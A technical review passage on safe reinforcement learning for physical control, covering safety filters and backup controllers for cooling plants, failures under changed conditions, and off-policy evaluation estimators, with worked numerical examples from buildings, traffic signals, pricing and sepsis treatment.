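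Projection changes the action as little as possible, here from 0.4 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues applied it to data-centre cooling by fitting a physical model of the room to records of safe operation, then searching for the smallest correction that the model predicted to be safe. Because the laws of heat transfer also hold above the temperature limit, the model stayed accurate in conditions missing from the records, whereas a neural network needed examples of overheating. In tests run only on simulated data centres, their method led to 94.5 to 99 per cent fewer violations than a reward penalty, though some remained, and used 18 to 26.6 per cent less power than conventional control.

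A control barrier function restricts how fast the system may approach the limit. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, such as h = 27 − T for a room at temperature T. In a version for discrete steps, every action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(current state)

with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0.5, the room may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step. From 26.6°C, it may warm to 26.8°C at most, which takes a cooling level of 0.8. The system stays in the safe region as long as the model's error bounds are right and some available action always meets the condition. If the action enters the equations linearly, a computer can find the nearest permitted action quickly. Finding a suitable h is harder, especially when obstacles move.

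Another option is to plan several steps ahead. The software looks for a series of actions that respects the limits and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. It changes the learner's action only as far as such a plan requires. If it later finds no plan, it carries out the rest of the previous one. This method guarantees that the limits hold only if the model's errors are bounded, the controller is proven to keep the system in the final region, and each control cycle leaves enough time for the computation.

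With any of these methods, the proof applies to the model, and it holds for the real system only if the model allows for everything that can happen there. If new servers warmed the room by 1.3°C per step instead of the modelled 0.8°C, the check would still allow a cooling level of 0.6, even though the room would warm from 26.6 to 27.3°C.

### The pessimistic filter

Few buildings have a model with proven error bounds. The chiller project used a pessimistic filter instead, which learns its predictions from data and adds a margin for uncertainty. For a limit u on a later reading, the filter allows action a in state s only if

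μ(s, a) + ασ(s, a) ≤ u

Here μ is the predicted reading, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and α is the multiplier that sets the degree of caution. Luo and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and the data in a different order. Each network predicted the highest value the reading would reach within a set period, or the lowest value if the limit was a minimum. The average of these predictions is μ, and their standard deviation is σ.

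For example, an action might have a predicted temperature of 26.2°C when the limit is 27°C and the uncertainty multiplier is 2. If the uncertainty is 0.3°C, the filter allows the action because 26.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 26.8°C. If the uncertainty is 0.5°C, the total is 27.2°C and the filter blocks it. The filter therefore blocks unfamiliar actions when the predicted temperature is close to the limit, but allows them when it is well below.

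The standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, but the networks can all be wrong in the same way, so the margin does not correspond to a known probability of safety. Choosing actions by predicted energy use increases the risk, much as taking the maximum favours overestimates in offline learning. Cooling too little usually saves energy, so if an unsafe action passes the safety check, the controller is likely to choose it.

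The chiller models whose predictions did not depend on the actions show how a model can be wrong with high confidence. If every network predicts from the state alone, all actions in a given state get the same μ and σ, so the filter passes all of them or none. The usual accuracy score did not reveal the fault because the actions hardly varied in most of the records.

Luo and colleagues found it by testing whether the predictions responded to actions as engineers would expect. They changed one action at a time, such as moving a chiller's setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit or switching off one of two chillers at low load, and compared the predicted effect with a few dozen known relationships. The average error on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To reduce this error, the team cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and trained only on data from the learned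 controller's own operation, although the rule-based program had produced about ten times as much. They accepted that these changes sometimes worsened the usual accuracy score.

A filter also cannot detect problems that arise after its prediction period. The chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so stopping one was safe only if the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules for how many chillers to run instead of using the model for that decision.

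When no action passed the safety checks in the chiller project, Rawat describes control returning to the rule-based program. This could happen because the limits contradicted each other as well as because the available actions were dangerous. The rule-based program is a reasonable fallback because it has a record of running the plant, but that record does not prove that it is safe. During the trial, it also broke some of the stated limits, at a rate comparable to the learned controller's.

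### Switching to a backup controller

A fallback protects the system only if it takes over while recovery is still possible. The Simplex design pairs a high-performing but untrusted controller with a simpler backup that engineers have verified. Wang and colleagues object that the versions they reviewed switch only after the system has entered an unsafe state, and that frequent interruptions may slow learning.

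*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) switches to the backup earlier. It defines an inner region within the safe one, and the learner has control only inside it. When the state reaches the inner boundary, the backup takes over. The backup must keep the system within the outer limits, use only permitted actions and return the state to the inner region by the end of its turn. The learner then resumes control.

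The gap between the boundaries allows for delays in sensing, computing, communication and machinery. In the server room, the temperature can rise by 1°C per step with the cooling off. The learner stays in control at a reading just under 25°C, and the next reading may be almost 26°C, which triggers the switch to the backup. If the backup's command takes effect one step late, the room may reach almost 27°C before the cooling starts. The inner boundary therefore has to be at 25°C, two degrees below the limit.

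Safety now depends on the backup and the trigger, whatever the learned policy does. The trigger needs accurate sensors, and the backup needs a physical model that is still accurate when the backup takes over. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier designs because engineers may have verified the backup only for ordinary conditions, and not for conditions such as freezing rain. Their own backup handles only the safety-critical functions, and they designed it to respond to such conditions in real time.

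The learner also trains on records of the backup's recoveries, which make up a larger share of each training batch near the edge of the safe region. Ordinary operation seldom produces such data because a competent policy rarely approaches that edge. Mao and colleagues report that the framework was effective both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. Testing on the robot is much quicker than testing on a cooling plant, which might need months to produce as many takeovers.

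### What caution costs

Safety margins usually reduce performance somewhat. In the server room, if the warming were known exactly, a cooling level of 0.4 would be enough at 26.6°C. The allowance of 0.2°C for other influences raises the minimum to 0.6. Doubling the allowance raises it to 0.8 and also removes the safety guarantee. The worst-case warming becomes 1.2°C per step, while full cooling removes only 1.0°C, so no starting temperature would be safe indefinitely. In the filter example, raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 gives 26.2 + 0.9 = 27.1°C, so the filter blocks the action it had previously allowed.

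Some excess caution comes from how people write the limits. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the rule-based program. Several times, they found that the rule-based program had taken an action that the learned controller would also have chosen if their limits had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

How the safety check intervenes also affects learning. Projection moves every rejected action to the edge of the safe set, so the learner tries those borderline actions far more often than the ones inside. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. All three kept the system safe, but replacement, one of the simplest, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Performance improved further when the learner received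 a penalty each time the check intervened. A penalty can therefore help teach the policy to avoid unsafe actions when something else enforces the limit.

Collecting more data can reduce the performance lost to caution, because the safety margin can shrink as the model improves. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods often tightened their limits too much. Their method samples several models that are plausible given the data, and accepts a policy only if it stays within the safety limit in all of them. Suppose the limit is 27°C and five models predict peak temperatures of 26.0, 26.1, 26.2, 26.3 and 27.4°C. The policy would pass if only the average of 26.4°C were checked, but this method would reject it because the last prediction is over the limit.

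The guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. If each sample has a probability p of being close enough, the number needed for a confidence of 1 − δ is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 299 samples if p is one in a hundred, and about three million if p is one in a million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not apply to those smaller samples. The proof also assumes that the engineers can bound the error of their initial model and already have one policy that is safe under every model within that bound.

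A version with neural networks, which the proof does not cover, was tested on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The car started with a policy trained on recorded drives and continued to learn on the track, making 60 decisions a second. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Over three repetitions, the method improved on the initial policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training.

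The model-car test had only three repetitions, but its result matches the simulations, where checking only the average led to breaches of the limit on both tasks. The method limits the expected total safety cost of a run, so it does not rule out a single hard collision. It also learns in separate runs, and someone must return the car to the start after each one. A plant that operates around the clock cannot be reset this way.

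## Why do learned policies fail when conditions change?

A learned policy can fail in two ways when conditions change. It may encounter states unlike any in its training data, where its output is an untested extrapolation. This can happen even if the equipment responds as it did before, for example during the first heatwave after installation. Alternatively, the states may look familiar but the transition function P(s′ | s, a) has changed, meaning that the equipment responds differently and an action that used to work no longer does.

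### Five kinds of shift

A policy trained in a simulator first faces changed conditions when it moves to the real system. In the Madrid house, Manjavacas and colleagues found that the underfloor valves took one to two minutes to open or close, whereas the simulated valves moved instantly. This delay hardly mattered because the policy made a decision only every half hour. Lost commands were more serious. The relays operating the valves depended on the house's Wi-Fi, and the metal enclosures that normally hold such equipment weaken the signal. When a relay lost its connection, its valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision.

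A policy moved to a new site can face different equipment, surroundings and goals. *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers* (Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) describes the transfer of a heating controller between two offices on the same floor of a Swiss research building. The offices are almost the same size, but one faces south-west and the other south-east. The second office also has a façade that adjusts to the sun and a ventilation system built into its heated ceiling. Its permitted temperature range was 23 to 25°C, compared with 21 to 23°C in the first. The differences are larger when dispatch policies move between cities or treatment policies move between hospitals.

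Conditions also change over time at a single site. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* describes how a particle accelerator drifts because of temperature changes, radiation damage and mechanical settling. Its simulator does not change with it. In a cooling plant, a worn pump moves less water for the same command.

A policy can itself change the conditions it operates in. In the health apps that Gazi and colleagues discuss, people who receive badly timed prompts may start to ignore them, so the policy faces less responsive users than those in its training data. If it responds by sending more prompts, it may drive them away altogether.

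Other agents may adapt to the policy while pursuing their own goals. In simulation, the policy had controlled the heating alone, but the occupants in Madrid could also change the setting. Underfloor heating warms a room slowly, and they sometimes raised the setting repeatedly when nothing seemed to happen. Their changes could trigger unnecessary heating and counteract the policy's decisions. Advising them about the slow response did not fully solve the problem.

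### How small errors compound

Each action affects the next state, so a small error in a model can alter everything that follows. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the effect on the return. It measures the mismatch ε between model and reality by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the next step. The distance is 0 if the two always agree and 1 if their predictions never overlap. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the same policy's expected returns in the model and in reality satisfy

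|V_real − V_model| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

If the model predicts the wrong next state with probability ε, the worst case is that the right state is worth the maximum possible return, R/(1 − γ), and the wrong one is worth nothing. The error at one step then lowers the expected return by up to γεR/(1 − γ). If the same error can occur at every later step, the maximum total loss, after discounting, is this amount multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

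With γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is

0.99 × 0.01 × 1 / 0.01² = 99

The highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore allows a simulator that is wrong by only one percentage point per step to predict a return of 100 for a policy that achieves a return of only 1 in the plant.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the standard calculation counts some of the error more than once. It adds 1 per cent of new disagreement at every step, which makes 100 per cent after 100 steps. But a history that has already diverged cannot diverge again. At least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the probability is still shared after 100 steps. When the model has the right rewards, their exact worst case is

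R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 100 − 50.3 = 49.7

A simple example reaches this limit. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and in the simulator it runs forever. The real machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each step, so its discounted total is about 50, compared with 100 in the simulator.

Choosing the policy that performs best in the simulator can double the loss, because the simulator may underestimate the policy that is actually best and overestimate the one chosen. Doubling 49.7 gives about 99.5, so even the improved bound guarantees very little in this case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees must come from changing how simulators learn, since the analysis itself leaves little room for improvement.

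### Why practice is often better than the bound

The bound assumes that every error does as much damage as possible, but most slow physical systems recover from small errors. Suppose a room warms 0.1°C more per step than its simulator predicts. Without correction, it would be 6°C too warm after 60 steps. If heat loss and the controller's responses to new readings together remove a tenth of the deviation each step, the deviation levels off at 1°C.

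Total variation distance also ignores the size of an error. If a simulator always predicts 24.1°C and the room always reaches 24.0°C, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, the maximum, even though a 0.1°C error would hardly affect how well a policy controls the room.

Errors also matter less in states the policy rarely visits. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that averages the mismatch over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the model. A building simulator that is wrong about frozen pipes can still be adequate for a policy that keeps the building warm.

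*A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (Goldfeder and Sipple, 2023) describes a calibrated simulator of a real two-storey building with 127 heating and cooling devices. The simulated temperatures drifted from the real ones by just over half a degree in six hours. This is encouraging, but accurate temperatures under the existing controller do not prove that the simulator predicts the effect of new actions. Training can also favour actions whose results the simulator overestimates, for the same reason that offline learning does.

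### Measurements on real equipment

Few studies have compared the same learned policy in simulation and on real equipment. At the ETA Research Factory, the learned controller beat the rule-based one in simulation but not on the real network. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a more favourable result, from a policy that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified thermal model of a real building, fitted to measured data. In simulation, the policy controlled temperature as well as an ideal predictive controller but used 29 per cent more energy. In the building, over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68 per cent over the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

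These two comparisons suggest that a policy can fall short of the ideal in a simulator and still improve on the simple rules that run most buildings. They use different baselines, so the difference between their figures does not measure how much performance is lost in moving from simulation to reality.

The test in the two Swiss offices also moved a controller to a second site. Coraci and colleagues first trained it in a detailed simulation of one office, then ran it in the real room, where it continued learning. To transfer it to the other office, they combined imitation learning, in which a controller learns by copying another's decisions, with further training in use. The transferred controller cut energy use by 6 to 40 per cent and improved temperature control by 30 to 50 per cent, compared with rule-based controllers, conventional feedback controllers and one that learned from scratch.

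However, the competing controllers ran in simulations of the office, so these gains depend partly on how accurate the simulations were. Both offices also had the same kind of ceiling heating, and their controllers used the same measurements and controlled only a valve setting. The test is good evidence that experience from one room can help in a similar one, but it provides little evidence about moving to a building with different equipment.

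Sensors and actuators can severely reduce a learned policy's performance even when the task stays the same. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a rig in which a program views a screen through a camera and plays Atari games through an emulated keyboard. The games were the same as in simulation, but the program trained in simulation had a performance loss of 1,160 per cent relative to human level on the rig. A program trained directly on the rig reached about 49 per cent of human level after 10 million steps. Late actions do more harm in a fast game than in a heating system, so the size of this loss cannot be used to estimate losses in buildings.

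### Which mismatches do most harm?

Researchers can rarely change one condition at a time on real equipment, so in *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used a second simulation in place of the real world. They trained traffic-light controllers on ten road networks based on places in the United States, Germany and China, then altered the sensors, the execution of actions, the traffic dynamics or the goal.

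Delayed actions did the most harm. The traffic-light controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, but the lights changed 20 to 60 seconds later. Faulty sensing and altered traffic did less harm, and restrictions on the order of the lights did the least, much less than the delays. Congested networks generally suffered most, perhaps because a badly timed green light has more effect when long queues are waiting.

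The team also tested 18 remedies. The most effective ones for delays predicted what the traffic would look like when the lights changed. They assumed a 20-second delay but still helped when the real delay was longer. Training with the delay but acting on the current traffic recovered much less of the lost performance. Problems that caused larger initial losses were not necessarily harder to fix.

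No remedy for changes in sensing, traffic or goals worked everywhere. When sensors failed, even the best method could lengthen journeys compared with doing nothing. These results come from simulation, mostly with one run per combination, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. But the difference between predicting a delay's effect and merely training with the delay is large enough to be useful when designing a controller.

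### Training for a range of conditions

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's uncertain parameters from one training run to the next. For a server room, engineers might vary the servers' heat, the cooling strength and the thermometer's error. The policy learns to do well on average across these simulated rooms. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two projects in which policies trained this way worked on real accelerators with little or no further training.

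The range of training conditions has to include the ones that matter. Varying the thickness of a wall does not prepare a policy for lost Wi-Fi commands. But a very wide range makes learning harder. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied the bodies in four simulated tasks, learning slowed on all four as the ranges grew. For the cart and pole, the narrowest range of pole lengths was 0.9 to 1.1 and the widest was 0.3 to 3.0.

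Robust training prepares for the worst model in a chosen set instead of the average one. It looks for the policy π that solves

max over π, min over p in 𝒫: J(π, p)

where 𝒫 is the set of possible transition functions and J is the expected return. The following hypothetical returns show how the two approaches can lead to different choices.

| Policy | Clean chiller | Fouled chiller | Average if fouled 10% of the time |
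|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 94 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 79 |

Domain randomisation with the same 10 per cent frequency would select A, while robust training would select B because its worst result is better. B earns 20 units less return than A whenever the chiller is clean. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that robust policies tend to be too conservative, although softer versions reduce this by putting less weight on the worst case. Robust training also protects only against the conditions modelled in 𝒫, so if the chiller becomes dirtier than in any of those models, neither figure for B applies.

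Early tests of generalisation relied mostly on games and robots. Procgen, introduced in 2020, generates new levels for 16 kinds of video game. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 6,000 simulated buildings of six types in *Building2Building*. In one experiment, they trained 100 specialist policies, each for a different house, and compared them with policies trained on many other houses.

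The specialist policies were substantially better at keeping a constant temperature, the only goal in this test. The general policies controlled most of the unseen houses reasonably well but failed in a few. Adding details such as floor area and year of construction to the policy's inputs narrowed the gap. For an operator with hundreds of buildings, the few failures matter more than the typical result because someone has to find and fix each failing building.

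*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) describes transfer between buildings as arguably the largest unsolved problem in its field.

### Inferring the current conditions

An adaptive policy estimates its operating conditions and adjusts to them. In the chiller example, it could compare the cooling requested with the cooling delivered, infer how dirty the heat exchangers are, and act like A or B accordingly, rather than using a single compromise for both conditions.

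*Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026) tests, in simulation, a predictive controller that starts without any training on the target building and learns the building's thermal behaviour while running it. The controller beat three conventional controllers in every test building. Performance fell when the researchers froze its estimates of that behaviour, and the loss was almost twice as large on a set of buildings with cold weather from real years as on the validation set.

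The cold set also showed that settings which had passed validation were a poor choice. When both controllers had the same 5°C frost target, the controller's lead over a tuned conventional controller shrank to 1.4 per cent on this set. A test under ordinary weather would not have shown the value of updating or the narrower lead.

Inferring what has changed takes time and, like learning from logs, requires varied actions. An adaptive policy may also infer the wrong cause. If a room cools because someone opened a window, the policy may infer that the heating is weak and adjust for a fault that does not exist.

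### Building physics into the model

Building known physics into a model can stop it from making impossible predictions. For example, engineers can design a neural network so that opening a cooling valve never raises the predicted temperature. This would have prevented the hotel simulator described by Ali and colleagues from predicting that more cooling makes a room warmer.

Manjavacas and colleagues cite a learned controller with a physically consistent network that ran a real radiant ceiling. It reduced the load on the ceiling panels by 33 per cent compared with a baseline controller. This shows that such a design can work on real equipment, but the reduction is for the whole controller, so we cannot tell how much the network's physical consistency contributed.

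A model can obey the laws of heat transfer and still be wrong about a particular building, for example by assuming the wrong amount of sunlight. In Madrid, large ground-floor windows often let in enough sun to overheat rooms whose heating valves were already closed. The team could make its weather data more realistic, but no heating policy could remove that heat.

### Periodic retraining

Retraining can adapt a policy to slow changes that nobody modelled, provided their effects appear in the new records. Manjavacas and colleagues propose adding records from the real house to the simulated data, so that the policy can improve without experiments on the occupants. They have not yet tested this over several heating seasons.

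Choosing which records to train on involves a compromise. If a plant was repaired after last winter, data from before the repair may no longer describe it accurately, but they may also be the only data that show how it behaves in the cold. Daily retraining, as in the chiller project, shortens the time that a model stays out of date but does not solve this problem.

*Very Exciting* (2026), a study of models that predict building temperatures, cites work in which continuing to train a general model on a new building did not necessarily improve its predictions. Another study it cites found that repeated updates over time appeared important.

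There is still little field evidence on gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that learned controllers have performed worse under changing conditions in the field, and that simplified assumptions about computing loads make simulated results look better. A trial lasting days or weeks is too short to show how often a controller will need retraining over several years.

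### Which shifts does a safety filter catch?

A safety filter can protect against a bad policy as long as the filter's model of the plant is still accurate. For example, unusual weather might lead the policy to choose too little cooling in the server room with the 27°C limit. If the weather's effect stays within the filter's allowance for disturbances, the filter blocks the action, even if the policy has never encountered such weather.

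Fouling is more dangerous because it changes the effect of the cooling. Suppose it reduces what full cooling removes per step from 1.0°C to 0.9°C. At 26.6°C, the filter still allows a cooling level of 0.6, which now removes 0.54°C. With the worst-case warming of 1.0°C, the room reaches 27.06°C and breaks the limit. Even full cooling can no longer offset that warming.

A faulty thermometer causes the same problem without any change in the equipment. If it reads 0.3°C too low, the filter treats a room at 26.9°C as one at 26.6°C. The same cooling level then lets the room reach 27.3°C.

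| Change | Is the filter's model still valid? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar weather or load, within the assumed limits | Yes | The filter blocks unsafe actions |
| The policy's reward no longer matches the goal | Yes | The filter blocks unsafe actions but allows wasteful ones |
| Move to another site | Only if engineers adapt it to the new site | An old model may allow unsafe actions |
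| Wear, fouling or sensor drift | Not if it exceeds the model's error margin | The filter may allow unsafe actions |
| People override the controls | Only if the model allows for their actions | Overrides may defeat a safe command |

The chiller project's learned filter widened its margin in some unfamiliar states. But if no sensor measures the fouling, the inputs look the same as before and the margin may not widen. Comparing the model's predictions with later readings can reveal this error during operation, though only after the filter has relied on the faulty model.

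Mao and colleagues warn that a backup controller based on a physical model can have the same weakness. A rule that turns on full cooling at 25°C needs no model while it runs, but it still needs an accurate thermometer and enough cooling capacity to lower the temperature.

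## Can a policy be judged from past records?

A hospital cannot let an untested policy treat patients to find out whether it works. A live trial in a cooling plant is less dangerous but slow, because the new and existing controllers both need to run for months in similar weather. Off-policy evaluation is used to estimate beforehand how well a new policy would perform, from records of decisions made by a different policy, called the behaviour policy.

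In supervised learning, a team can set aside some labelled examples and check a program's answers against them. A new policy can't be checked against decision records in the same way. If a doctor gave drug A and the new policy would have given drug B, nobody knows how that patient would have responded to B.

### Three estimators

Importance sampling gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a record with T steps is

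w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and b(a | s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. The estimated value from n records with returns G is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wG

Suppose the behaviour policy chose a high setpoint in 20 per cent of cases and the new policy would always choose one. Each record with a high setpoint gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the others get zero. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are right and the behaviour policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy would take. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, which adds a small bias but usually makes the estimate less erratic.

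Fitted Q-evaluation learns the new policy's value function from the records. It repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the available actions a′. This is the Bellman target from offline learning, except that it averages over the new policy's own choices instead of taking the maximum. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) over the starting states. The method does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities. It does need a model flexible enough to represent the true values, and good coverage, meaning that the logs contain the states and actions the new policy would produce.

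The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. For a single decision, it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [Q̂(s, π) + ρ(r − Q̂(s, a))]

where Q̂ is a fitted value function and Q̂(s, π) is its average over the new policy's choices. If Q̂ predicts a reward of 8 for the high setpoint but the logged rewards average 10, the weighted correction adds the missing 2. For several steps, the estimator works backwards through each record and applies the same correction at every step:

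V̂ₜ = Q̂(sₜ, π) + ρₜ(rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

With enough data, the result is right if either Q̂ or the behaviour policy's probabilities are right. Rawat tested this in a simulation by deliberately getting one or both wrong. The average error was 1.71 with both wrong and indistinguishable from zero with only one wrong. However, when only the probabilities were wrong, the typical error in a single log was 6.4, compared with 0.76 when both were right. An operator usually has only one log, so a low average error across many logs is little help.

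### Causes missing from the records

All three estimators assume that decisions in one record do not affect outcomes in another. Ride-hailing can easily break this assumption, since sending a driver to one passenger makes that driver unavailable to others. The estimators also assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors give a stronger drug to patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty, the drug appears harmful because frail patients die more often. Problems like this are part of the dispute over learned sepsis treatment, which the healthcare section covers.

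Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, measured the effect in a debt-collection simulator, where they could run each policy and compare its actual value with the estimates. Each log covered a million loans. Collectors could leave borrowers alone, send a message, phone or visit them, and offer a discount. Hidden factors, such as difficulty making payments, affected both a borrower's chance of repaying and the type of contact, and harder cases received more contact.

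For a policy of visiting every borrower, the log-based estimates were about a fifth too low. In one set of 20 runs, the doubly robust estimate averaged $57.50 per decision below the policy's actual value of $271. When the hidden factors still affected repayment but no longer affected the choice of contact, the researchers detected no average error.

Several simple estimators agreed closely while making this mistake. Medical studies sometimes report several estimators side by side for reassurance; *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, uses four. Agreement between them cannot rule out a hidden cause, because they all rely on the same incomplete records. Confidence intervals did not reveal the problem in the debt simulator either. The doubly robust intervals usually contained the true value when the hidden factors did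 not influence decisions, but mostly missed it when they did.

The error affected the choice of policy. When Prado and colleagues used the cash collected as the reward, visiting was the best of their four candidate policies, but the doubly robust estimator failed to pick it in nearly every run where hidden factors influenced decisions.

Randomising some decisions solves this problem, because a random choice cannot depend on a hidden cause. The simulator randomised 8 per cent of eligible decisions, and estimates from those alone showed no comparable error. But only about 1,300 to 1,450 of the roughly 59,000 randomised decisions matched any one candidate policy, so the confidence intervals were about three times as wide. The simulator does not reproduce any real lender's loans, so the size of the error may be quite different elsewhere.

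### Long horizons

Suppose a new policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the behaviour policy picks that action half the time. The chance that a record matches the new policy for 20 steps is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. In the chiller plant, 20 steps last only an hour and 40 minutes. Importance sampling gives a matching record a weight of about a million and every other record a weight of zero.

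Rawat works through a small example about when to replace an engine, using 12 records of four decisions each. The behaviour policy chose at random between keeping and replacing the engine. Only one record matched the new policy at all four steps, and without it the estimate of the new policy's value would have been zero. That record had a weight of 2⁴ = 16 and a return of 2.224, so the estimate was 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97. The true value was 2.05.

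The effective sample size shows how much usable data remains after weighting:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals n, the number of records, if all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as one record dominates. In the engine example it is 1. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of only 0.21 per cent of n on a large stroke registry, which is far too low for importance sampling.

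Extreme weights can also make a dangerous policy look good. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, a 2021 study of sepsis, gives the example of a policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so the records of most who died get weights close to zero. The policy gets a high score because most of the deaths barely count in the calculation.

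Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights over many steps. Another option is to weight each state by how often the two policies visit it, which works if the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next. In a simulation with five states and 500 records of 64 steps, Rawat found typical errors of 285 per cent of the true value for importance sampling, 124 per cent for the doubly robust estimator, 13 per cent for state weighting and 2.6 per cent for a directly fitted model. Fitting the model was easy because its form was correct and there were only five states.

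### Six pricing policies and three kinds of log

Rawat also tested whether the estimators could choose between policies in a simulation of a more complicated market. A firm offers 40 customers, one after another, one of six discounts ranging from zero to 25 per cent. Customers compare the offer with the average of the firm's past discounts, so frequent discounts make later ones less effective.

The six candidate policies were no discount, a fixed 5 per cent discount, a fixed 10 per cent discount, a random discount, the incumbent rule that maximised immediate profit, and a policy trained with conservative Q-learning. Offering no discount was best, with a true value of 3.95, and the incumbent was worst, at 3.61. The candidates with fixed rules included some random choices so that importance sampling would have more matching records.

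Each log contained 500 sequences of 40 customers. In one log, every discount was random. Another recorded the incumbent policy with 30 per cent random exploration. The third was a mixture in which each sequence was handled by one of seven past policies, either one of the six fixed discounts or the incumbent, again with 30 per cent exploration.

The table gives averages over ten random seeds. Rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the policies in the right order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. Regret is the value lost by choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

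| Estimator | Measure | Random log | Incumbent log | Mixture log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Rank correlation | −0.04 | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| | Regret | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Rank correlation | 0.05 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
| | Regret | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Importance sampling | Rank correlation | −0.30 | −0.65 | 0.03 |
| | Regret | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Picking one of the six policies at random would give an average regret of about 0.20, and fitted Q-evaluation did no better when it used the random log.

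The random log contained every action but few of the states that arise when a firm rarely discounts. If the six discounts are evenly spaced, random choices average 12.5 per cent, and customers come to expect roughly that. They expect much less from a firm that rarely discounts. Random pricing would almost never lower expectations that far, since the chance of ten customers in a row getting no discount is about one in 60 million. Under the no-discount policy, the discount customers expected was below the log's first percentile 75 per cent of the time.

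Fitted Q-evaluation therefore had to extrapolate. It undervalued the no-discount policy by 0.23 and overvalued the incumbent by 0.19, which reversed their order. In the mixture log, past policies had held discounts at different levels for whole sequences, so the log contained the relevant states and the error for the no-discount policy fell to 0.03.

The problem with importance sampling was instead its small effective sample size. On the random log, this was only about 1.5 to 2.6 out of 500 for most candidates. On the mixture log, it rose to an average of about 57 for the four candidates that resembled past policies, but stayed below 4 for the other two.

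An operator may therefore learn more from years of records under several control strategies than from small random variations around one strategy. However, the mixture log was unusually favourable because it included strategies closely related to most of the candidates. The simulation also had no hidden causes. In real records, a firm may have changed its prices for a reason nobody recorded, and only randomisation protects against that.

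### Choosing which policies to trial

An early test of these estimators gave more encouraging results. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 candidate policies for a simulated sepsis patient by varying the network size, learning rate and length of training. They ranked the candidates using 10,000 separate records of random treatment. Fitted Q-evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true values, compared with 0.74 for weighted importance sampling and 0.64 for a weighted doubly robust estimator. The value estimates learned during training had a rank correlation below 0.3.

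Two differences help explain why random logs worked here but failed in the pricing simulation. The simulated patient had only 1,440 possible states, and the records covered them well. The candidates here also included policies stopped after a single round of training, which were probably easy to tell from good ones, whereas the pricing candidates differed by less than 10 per cent.

The policy with the highest estimate was not always the best, but the top five almost always included one close to the best. Tang and Wiens recommend using an estimator that needs little computation to discard weak candidates and a more accurate one to rank the rest. Fitted Q-evaluation needs a lot of computation because it trains new models for every candidate. Using weighted importance sampling to cut the list from 96 candidates to 24 before applying fitted Q-evaluation gave equal or lower regret with much less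 computation, although this worked less well with only 500 records.

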